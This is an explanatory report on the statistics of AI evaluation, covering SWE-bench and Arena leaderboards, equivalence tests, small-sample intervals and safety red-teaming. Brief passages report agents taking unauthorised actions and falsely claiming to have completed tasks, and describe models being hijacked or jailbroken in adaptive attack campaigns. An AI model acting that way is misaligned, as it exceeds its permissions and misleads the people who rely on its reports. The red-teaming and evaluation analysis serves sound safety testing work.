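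The top thirty entries span only 44 tasks, or 8.8 points, so neighbours differ by about 1.5 tasks on average. No test on 500 tasks could have separated entries that close. Of all 435 pairs, 194 differ significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 41 after Holm's correction. The leaderboard can therefore separate some of the best entries in the top thirty from some of the worst.

The audit followed a method from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), which had found unresolved pairs to be less common on MMLU-Pro. On that benchmark of 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to detect reliably. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for correlation within subjects. One of the two extra pairs had a gap of 6.6 points, but much of that lead came from particular subjects. Liu and colleagues treat SWE-bench's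 tasks as independent, but the tasks come from only 12 software projects, so a similar adjustment might leave even fewer pairs separable.

Liu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks. Going down the leaderboard, each entry joins the current tier unless it differs significantly from that tier's leader. This gives tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries, or two tiers of 19 and 11 with Holm's correction. The boundaries depend on the rule, and two entries in the same tier may still differ. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) instead gives each system a range of plausible ranks.

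Agents at the top are hard to separate partly because they solve many of the same tasks. The top ten all solve 285 tasks and all fail another 51, which leaves 164 that distinguish any of them. Removing the shared tasks would make the scores look further apart without adding evidence, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result. When the audit rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but there was still no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs.

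### What the 734,000 tasks refer to

According to the audit, detecting a gap of 0.2 points, or one task in 500, would take about 734,000 tasks. This figure assumes that the two agents attempt separate sets of tasks, that both solve about 75%, and that the test should detect the gap 80% of the time. SWE-bench gives every agent the same tasks, so the figure doesn't estimate how many tasks the leaderboard would need.

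A second estimate in the audit, 26,000 tasks, does use pairing, which cuts the requirement by a factor of about 3.5. This estimate is based on a pair of systems with 54 disagreements and a gap of two tasks. That gap is twice the one used for the larger estimate, which cuts the requirement by a further factor of four. Dropping the 80% power requirement accounts for the last factor of two, so with 26,000 tasks, a true gap of this size would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting the original 0.2-point gap with pairing, 80% power and the median 61 disagreements would take about 240,000 tasks. No buyer has reason to pay for that, since a difference of one task in 500 hardly matters.

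More tasks help distinguish agents when they differ substantially. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. But the 24 entries' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so wide differences in ability explain much of that result.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

A leaderboard entry combines a language model with a *scaffold* (or harness), the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and manages its context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on Verified with nine scaffolds, solving between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range is 15.6 points, well above the 8.8-point range of the top thirty entries.

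These ranges overstate the effect of changing the scaffold alone. Different teams built the entries at different times, and only 46% of the Verified submissions name a single usable model. Even with the same scaffold and model, scores from different submission dates varied by a median of 5.4 points.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a controlled experiment, which the audit could not include. Liu and Han ran seven models in three current scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and also reran unchanged combinations of model and scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered a median of 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the same system. Four of the models also attempted 447 easier tasks, where 8 of the 12 differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. Averaged over those four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points,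 with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Some combinations of model and scaffold still work much better than others. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, but beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard ones with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and colleagues also found the ranking of scaffolds can reverse from one model to another, so nobody can correct a leaderboard by subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

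The maintainers have partly addressed this by running every model in mini-SWE-agent for the view of Verified that SWE-bench now shows by default. This makes the models easier to compare, but a buyer still can't tell from it how a model will perform in another scaffold. Hardware also affects scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another test of agents, Anthropic found a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

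### Showing that two systems are about equally good

The 29 non-significant results do not show that neighbours are equally good. Showing that requires an *equivalence test*, which applies the tolerated margin m in both directions. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that A is worse by m or more and one against the hypothesis that A is better by m or more. If each test has a 5% error rate, both reject their hypotheses when the 90% interval for the difference lies wholly between −m and +m. A non-inferiority test uses only the first test.

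The table applies this to the two leaders, to a pair with the median gap and median number of disagreements, and to both versions of the 14-task gap.

| Pair | Disagreements | Gap (points) | p-value | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two leaders | 18 to 18 | 0 | 1.00 | −2.0 to +2.0 |
| Median neighbours | 31 to 30 | 0.2 | 1.00 | −2.4 to +2.8 |
| 14-task gap, few disagreements | 24 to 10 | 2.8 | 0.024 | +0.9 to +4.7 |
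| 14-task gap, many disagreements | 60 to 46 | 2.8 | 0.21 | −0.6 to +6.2 |

With a margin of 3 points, the first two pairs pass as equivalent, which is a much more useful finding than "no significant difference".

Now suppose a buyer uses the better agent of a pair with a 14-task gap, and would accept a loss of up to 5 points in return for a lower price. With few disagreements, the cheaper agent is significantly worse but passes the non-inferiority test, because the loss is at most 4.7 points. With many disagreements, it is not significantly worse but fails, because the loss could be as large as 6.2. A buyer who relied on significance alone would make the wrong choice both times. (The 95% interval that drug regulators use is stricter, and the first agent would narrowly fail, at 5.1 points.)

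Two scores can be both significantly different and equivalent. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models performed significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences of up to 4.8 points were well within the equivalence margin of 10 points. That margin is generous, and a buyer of a Korean-language system might not accept it, but it is explicit. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

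The number of tasks needed depends on the share d of tasks on which the systems disagree:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² d/m²

For a 5% error rate, z₁ is 1.645. For a non-inferiority test to succeed 80% of the time when the systems are truly equal, z₂ is 0.842. The median pair of neighbours disagrees on 61 of 500 tasks, so with a margin of 2 points the test needs about 1,890 tasks. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so the same 80% success rate requires z₂ = 1.282 and about 2,610 tasks. Singh's tables also use 0.842 for equivalence, which gives a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%.

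### What a buyer can conclude

The leaderboard can help a buyer rule out much weaker systems, but it gives no good reason to prefer the first entry to the eighth. Among systems that pass a non-inferiority test, a buyer can reasonably choose by price or speed. Liu and Han found that, for the same model and tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest in some cases and three to four times as much in another.

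The audited entries are also out of date, as they were submitted between 2023 and 2025. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code solved about 93% of 492 Verified tasks, compared with the leaders' 79.2%. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. It had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It also had evidence that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions.

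The top scores are also close on newer benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 on 642 tasks, with intervals that almost coincide. On the 100 harder tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. That difference is not significant, but both models were far ahead of the third, which scored 46.5%, so the benchmark can narrow the choice to two models.

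Most buyers also have a higher standard than passing the tests. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had project maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grader, and found that they would have rejected many of them. A buyer can better judge whether the finalists meet its standard by trying them on tasks from the company's own code, each in the scaffold it would be used with. The trial has to be fairly large. Liu and Han estimate that 45 tasks are enough to detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

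## Arena: ranking models from human votes between two answers

Hidden tests can show whether a bug fix works, but no such test exists for a letter, a summary or a piece of advice. Arena, a website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, ranks models on such work using people's votes. A user types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the preferred answer or declares a tie. On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

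### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would mislead, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952, which gives each model a strength θ. The log-odds that A beats B are the difference between their strengths:

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ_A − θ_B

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and a clear vote as two wins or two losses. (Item response theory uses the same formula with a test question in place of one of the models.)

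The model can rank two systems that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5. If B beats C equally often, A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69% of the time. This assumes that a single number describes each system's strength against every opponent.

Arena converts strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

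P = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A 20-point lead gives odds of 10^(20/400) = 1.12, so the higher-rated model should win about 53% of votes, counting each tie as half a win. A 7-point lead corresponds to 51%, and a 100-point lead to 64%. In a slightly earlier November table, the 100th model was 87 points behind the first, so it would win about 38% of votes between the two.

Only differences between ratings mean anything. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Arena fixes the scale by assigning an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114.

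### Intervals and rank ranges

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of votes. With n votes between two equally good models, the log-odds have a standard error of 2/√n, which is 347/√n points. The 95% interval is therefore about ±680/√n points. For the 4,273 votes Gemini 4 Carbon had in the earlier table, this gives ±10, which matches the published figure. For the 1,000 votes Arena requires before listing a model, it gives about ±22.

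Arena used to compute its intervals by *bootstrapping*, drawing many new samples from the recorded votes and recalculating the ratings each time. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched in July 2025 to a formula based on the Central Limit Theorem, which gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation. Arena also began to give less weight to frequent pairings, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate the fit. This made the intervals wider. Huang and colleagues point out that bootstrap intervals assume independent votes, although one person may vote many times. As with questions about a shared passage, such clusters can make the intervals too narrow.

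Each model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the order of ratings, and a *rank spread*. Arena calculates the two ends of the spread as follows:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end

| Model, November 2026 | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
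|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1 to 3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501 to 1,513 | 3 to 10 |

Carbon's worst rank is 3 because two other models have intervals that extend above 1,516. Muse Wonder could be first, although its rating is 15 points lower than Carbon's.

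This rule is stricter than directly testing the difference between two models. If both have intervals of ±5 points and their errors are independent, a gap of just over 7 points is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 10. The rule therefore works here like a test at about the 0.6% level. This strictness partly offsets the higher risk of false positives from comparing many pairs of models on a long leaderboard.

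### Adjusting for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bold text. To separate this from the content, Arena adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + β(s_A − s_B)

Here s measures a feature of the answer's style, such as its length, and β is the effect of that feature on votes. Suppose A leads B by 50 points in the raw votes, but A's answers are usually longer, which accounts for 30 of those points. A's adjusted lead is then 20 points, so A would win about 53% of votes, instead of 57%, if both models wrote answers of the same length.

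The adjustment can go too far. A longer answer may win because it covers more of the question, and adjusting with β then removes credit for substance. The effect of style also varies by task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its web search leaderboard, and it went back to the plain model there while it investigated.

Arena corrects other biases in the same way. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It added one term because users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and another because models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

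### Removing two votes to change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes would have to be removed to change which model ranked first. Trying every possible subset of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

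Both votes were upsets in which one of these versions lost to a much weaker model. An upset affects the ratings more than an expected result because the fitted model gave it a low probability. Even so, removing two such losses would raise the rating of a model with 2,000 votes by only about one point, so the two versions must have been practically tied.

Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On their eight other datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial. Basketball rankings were also sensitive to chosen removals, and removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team. The finding therefore mostly reflects close competition at the top, and a reader who treats overlapping intervals as ties would already have considered these two models tied.

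Intervals only partly solve the problem. Removing 29 deliberately chosen votes (0.05%) changed which models shared first place under Arena's interval-based ranking. An interval accounts for random sampling, but not for the effect of a few mistaken or dishonest votes. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

### Picking the best of many variants

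Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised a different problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Arena under anonymous names and then published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.)

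Choosing the model with the highest score rewards luck as well as quality. Suppose a company tests several identical models, and each score has a standard error of s. Some models will score above their true rating by chance, and the company will pick the one with the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score is too high by an average of 0.56s for two models, 1.54s for ten, 1.87s for twenty and 2.0s for 27. With about 3,000 votes per model, s is about 5.6 points, so the best of 27 identical models would look about 11 points better than it is. That is roughly the gap between fourth and eleventh place in the November table.

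If the variants really differ, part of the gain is genuine. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true ratings. The winner's expected lead over the average variant is c√(τ² + s²), where c is the multiplier for N, and the genuine share of that lead is τ²/(τ² + s²). For twenty variants with 3,000 votes each:

| True spread τ | Apparent gain | Genuine gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
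| 5.6 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| 26 | 50 | 47 | 2 |

The last row bears on a later dispute over how much testing many variants raises the best score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing twenty variants raised it by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten. Arena replied that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of the spread between variants, and put the effect of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure is plausible, since the formula gives nearly 13 points for 50 identical variants. A gain of 50 points would require variants that differ a great deal, and most of it would then be real, because voters would like the selected variant more.

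Such a gain can still be unfair to a rival that tested only one version, and it may reflect the tastes of Arena's voters more than general quality. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

They tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the intervals, roughly ±21 points each, overlap. Chance alone would separate two identical models by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, and a company exploits this noise when it publishes only the better score.

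Arena also disputed other claims, saying that any developer could test several variants under a policy that had been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues had also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They showed that training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this result does not show a similar gain among human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

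Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. Fresh votes reduce the error caused by luck in the earlier ones. If 3,000 pre-release votes overstate a rating by 11 points, adding 27,000 fresh votes reduces the error to about one point. Counting only the fresh votes would remove this error immediately.

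Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every variant's score and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither. Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. A company that wants a listing before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also has a growing commercial interest in the industry it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports annualised revenue of $100 million from Arena's paid evaluation service.

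### What a rating can add to a release decision

Arena's ratings are good evidence about which answers its users prefer. A developer could use the same method for a non-inferiority test, which checks that users do not like an update noticeably less than the old version. If the margin is 10 rating points, meaning the update must win at least 48.6% of votes against the old version, the test would need about 9,500 votes between the two versions to succeed 80% of the time if they were equally popular.

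Small leads are rarely worth paying for. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard at 1,507 ± 5, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,505 ± 4 and cost half as much, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site.

The type of work can matter more than the overall rank. In the same week, Fable 5 was 14 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on text but 32 points behind it at building web pages, and neither pair of intervals overlapped. Buyers should therefore use the leaderboard closest to the work they need done.

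Votes are much weaker evidence of correctness, because users often don't know the answers to the questions they ask. Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in expert judgements, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argued that voters reward answers that look impressive. People can reasonably disagree about two answers of similar quality, so the 52% is not the share of votes that went to a wrong answer. But collecting more votes would not correct a shared preference for confident, well-formatted mistakes.

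A rating also cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. Ratings are relative, so the top model may still fail too often, and no score corresponds to an acceptable failure rate. Users may also vote for a model because it complied with a dangerous request. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, measures some failures separately, using records of agents at work to track unauthorised actions and false claims of having completed a task.

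## Small tests and rare failures: what few or no failures can show

In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored "100.0 ± 0.0" on a 30-problem mathematics test. The figure after the ± is the standard error. Read literally, this result implies that GPT-5.5 would never miss a problem of this kind.

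When the score p is 1, the factor 1 − p is 0, so the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 0 whether n is 30 or 3. The same happens when p is 0. Miller's clustered and paired formulas also give 0 in these cases, because they measure how much the results vary, and here the results are all identical.

CAISI probably made more than 30 attempts. Other models' scores on the same test, such as 99.5 ± 0.5 and 98.6 ± 0.8, match 209 and 207 successes in 210 attempts, or seven attempts at each of the 30 problems. Seven successes out of seven on each problem are good evidence that GPT-5.5 can reliably solve these particular problems. For new problems of the same kind, the cautious sample size is still 30, the number of problems.

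### Intervals that work on small tests

The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, avoids the collapse by calculating the standard error at each candidate value of the true accuracy θ instead of at the observed score p. It keeps every θ for which

|p − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96.

Solving this for θ gives the two ends of the interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

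For a perfect score, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 30 out of 30, the lower end is 30/33.84, so the interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

Two other methods give nearly the same answer. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* contains every accuracy that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its coverage is never below 95% but is often well above it, so the interval is often wider than necessary. The Bayesian *beta-binomial* method starts from a flat prior. After k successes in n trials, the posterior distribution for θ is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and its middle 95% is the credible interval.

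The last column below shows how often each interval would contain a model's true accuracy if that accuracy were 95% and the model took many different 30-item tests.

| Method | Interval for 30 of 30 | Coverage at a true accuracy of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 100% to 100% | 78% |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% | 94% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 88.4% to 100% | 98% |
| Beta-binomial, flat prior | 88.8% to 99.9% | 94% |

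The standard confidence interval formula does badly for a model with a true accuracy of about 95% on a 30-item test, mainly because the model gets all 30 items right 21% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single wrong value, 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against the standard formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. (CLT stands for the Central Limit Theorem, on which the formula rests.) They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, simulated 200 tests of each size for each accuracy, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. For the smaller sizes, one can calculate the coverage directly from the same set-up:

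| Items | Coverage of the standard 95% interval | Tests with every item right or every item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 50% | 50% |
| 10 | about 77% | 18% |
| 30 | about 87% | 6% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 2% |

With 3 or 10 items, most of the intervals that missed the true value did so because they collapsed to zero width at a score of 0% or 100%. With 100 items, this collapse caused only about a quarter of the misses, and the rest came from intervals that were too narrow or badly centred. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

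The simulation favours the Bayesian method because the true accuracies were drawn from its flat prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with true accuracies concentrated around high, medium or low values. The Bayesian intervals were then often too wide on small tests, but their coverage was generally no lower than that of the standard formula.

The standard formula still has advantages. It needs no prior and handles partial credit, and Anthropic recommends reporting its standard error with every score. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it usually suffices when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. On medium-sized tests, the choice often makes little difference. For the earlier example of 90% on GPQA Diamond's 198 items, the Wilson interval is 85.0% to 93.4%, and the standard formula gives 86% to 94%.

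The number of items is only a rough guide to when the standard error formula is safe to use, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a cutoff. The number of failures also matters, because the formula gives a standard error of zero for a system that makes no mistakes, even on 5,000 items.

### Small tests with clusters or pairs

For items that come in groups, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. These rates vary around the overall accuracy by an amount estimated from the data. In their simulations of small tests, only this model had the right coverage, while Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. However, the simulated data again came from the Bayesian model itself. Hierarchical models, such as those of the UK AI Security Institute, extend this idea by sharing information between related tasks when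 each has little data.

For two models on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues propose another Bayesian method, which estimates both accuracies and the correlation between the models' results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that a simpler method works better. The *Bonett-Price interval* adds one imaginary item to each of the two kinds of disagreement. If A alone solves b items and B alone solves c, then

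b′ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c′ = (c + 1)/(n + 2),

and the interval for the difference is

b′ − c′ ± 1.96√((b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)²)/(n + 2)).

Suppose two models both solve all 30 problems on a test. The standard paired formula estimates their difference as zero, with a standard error of zero. The Bonett-Price interval runs from −8.7 to +8.7 percentage points, which rightly allows for a sizeable difference on other problems.

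In Arawjo's simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items. None of the bootstrap methods reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 items. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

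### The rule of three

Small counts matter most when an evaluator wants to certify that a system's failure rate is below a limit. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995. For the 30 mathematics problems, the bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

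The guarantee is again about the procedure. A system that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing a 299-trial test.

The table shows how often a system with a given failure rate would nevertheless produce a clean result, according to Kaur.

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
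| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A result of no failures on it is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. The result supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, which a developer could report instead of only stating that no failures occurred.

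A test can also allow some failures if it is larger. One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so certifying a 1% limit takes 473 trials with one failure or 628 with two, compared with 299 with none. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses a looser standard, a 5% limit at 90% confidence. That takes 45 trials with no failures or 77 with one.

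The 5% risk of a wrong approval is only a convention. Kaur instead derives the strength of evidence needed from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. The test must then shift the odds in favour of "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 trials without a failure. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

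### Related prompts and determined attackers

Safety tests often contain many variations on a few templates, so the trials form clusters and are not independent. A rough correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Three hundred prompts without a failure are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

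Kaur recommends estimating ρ from the run or stating an upper limit for it. A run without failures has no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the evaluator must get it from elsewhere, perhaps from a weaker model that does fail. In the worst case, all prompts from a template succeed or fail together, so the 300 prompts amount to 12 trials and the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which describes a test that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced at least one harmful response, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

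The rule of three also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the system will face, but attackers search for requests that work. In CAISI's tests, none of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 into carrying out a malicious task. Against attacks that an automated system developed specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models. Resisting a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist an attacker who can adapt.

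An evaluator can also test adaptive attacks, but has to count each whole attack as one trial. For example, if an expert tries a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, they count as one trial. If five independent attacks like this all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the next one's chance of success is 45%.

Even so, a failed attack campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the same method usually succeeds against unsafe models. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failure then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign also broke acceptable models 90% of the time, its failure would not change the odds. Developers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that they almost never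 report it. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials to certify a failure rate of at most 1%, but one failure occurs. The evaluator extends the test to 473 trials, where one failure is allowed, and if necessary to 628 and then 773. Each test alone has a 5% error rate, but a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has up to four chances to pass, and it will pass 10.7% of the time.

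*CORE-RL* recommends adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. For a system exactly at the limit, following this advice with the paper's two test sizes, 45 and then 77, would raise the risk of a wrong approval from 10% to 14.5%.

Sequential tests allow early stopping without increasing this risk. Many recent ones use *e-values*. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim that the system is unsafe, in a game that would be fair if the claim were true.

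To certify a 1% limit, the evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a lower failure rate q that the system might really have, such as 0.1%. The capital then changes after every trial:

- a success multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − 0.01) = 1.009
- a failure multiplies it by q/0.01 = 0.1

If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the evaluator loses money on average. Either way, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the result after every trial and certify the system as soon as the capital reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same threshold, 1/α for an error rate of α, to evaluations of language models.

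This flexibility requires relatively few extra trials. With no failures, certification takes 332 trials, compared with 299 for the fixed test. With one failure, it takes 587, compared with 473. The fixed test for zero failures is equivalent to betting with q = 0, which makes the capital grow as fast as possible until the first failure permanently reduces it to zero.

The choice of sequential method matters more. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all valid at once. The formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a margin of √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)) to the observed failure rate, where n is the number of trials and δ is the permitted error. At δ = 0.05, certifying a 1% limit takes about 32,000 trials without a failure. The number is so large because the formula allows for as much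 random variation as a system that fails half the time would have, far more than a system that rarely fails has.

E-values also let an auditor choose the next case based on earlier results, as in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). That method tests whether a failure mode exists. Its guarantee limits false alarms, so an audit that finds nothing does not provide the same assurance that the system is safe.

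### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

People send popular models billions of requests. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a billion requests would produce about a thousand failures. Certifying such a rate with the rule of three would take three million trials without a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from a few hundred or thousand requests. Besides recording whether each request produced a failure, they measure its *elicitation probability*, which is how often the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. A test with no failures can still reveal that some requests have a one in 10,000 chance of causing one.

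The forecast depends on how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of requests grows. Each probability p becomes a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a nearly straight line at the top end:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

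Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. At a share of 1/n, the extended line gives the expected score of the riskiest of n requests.

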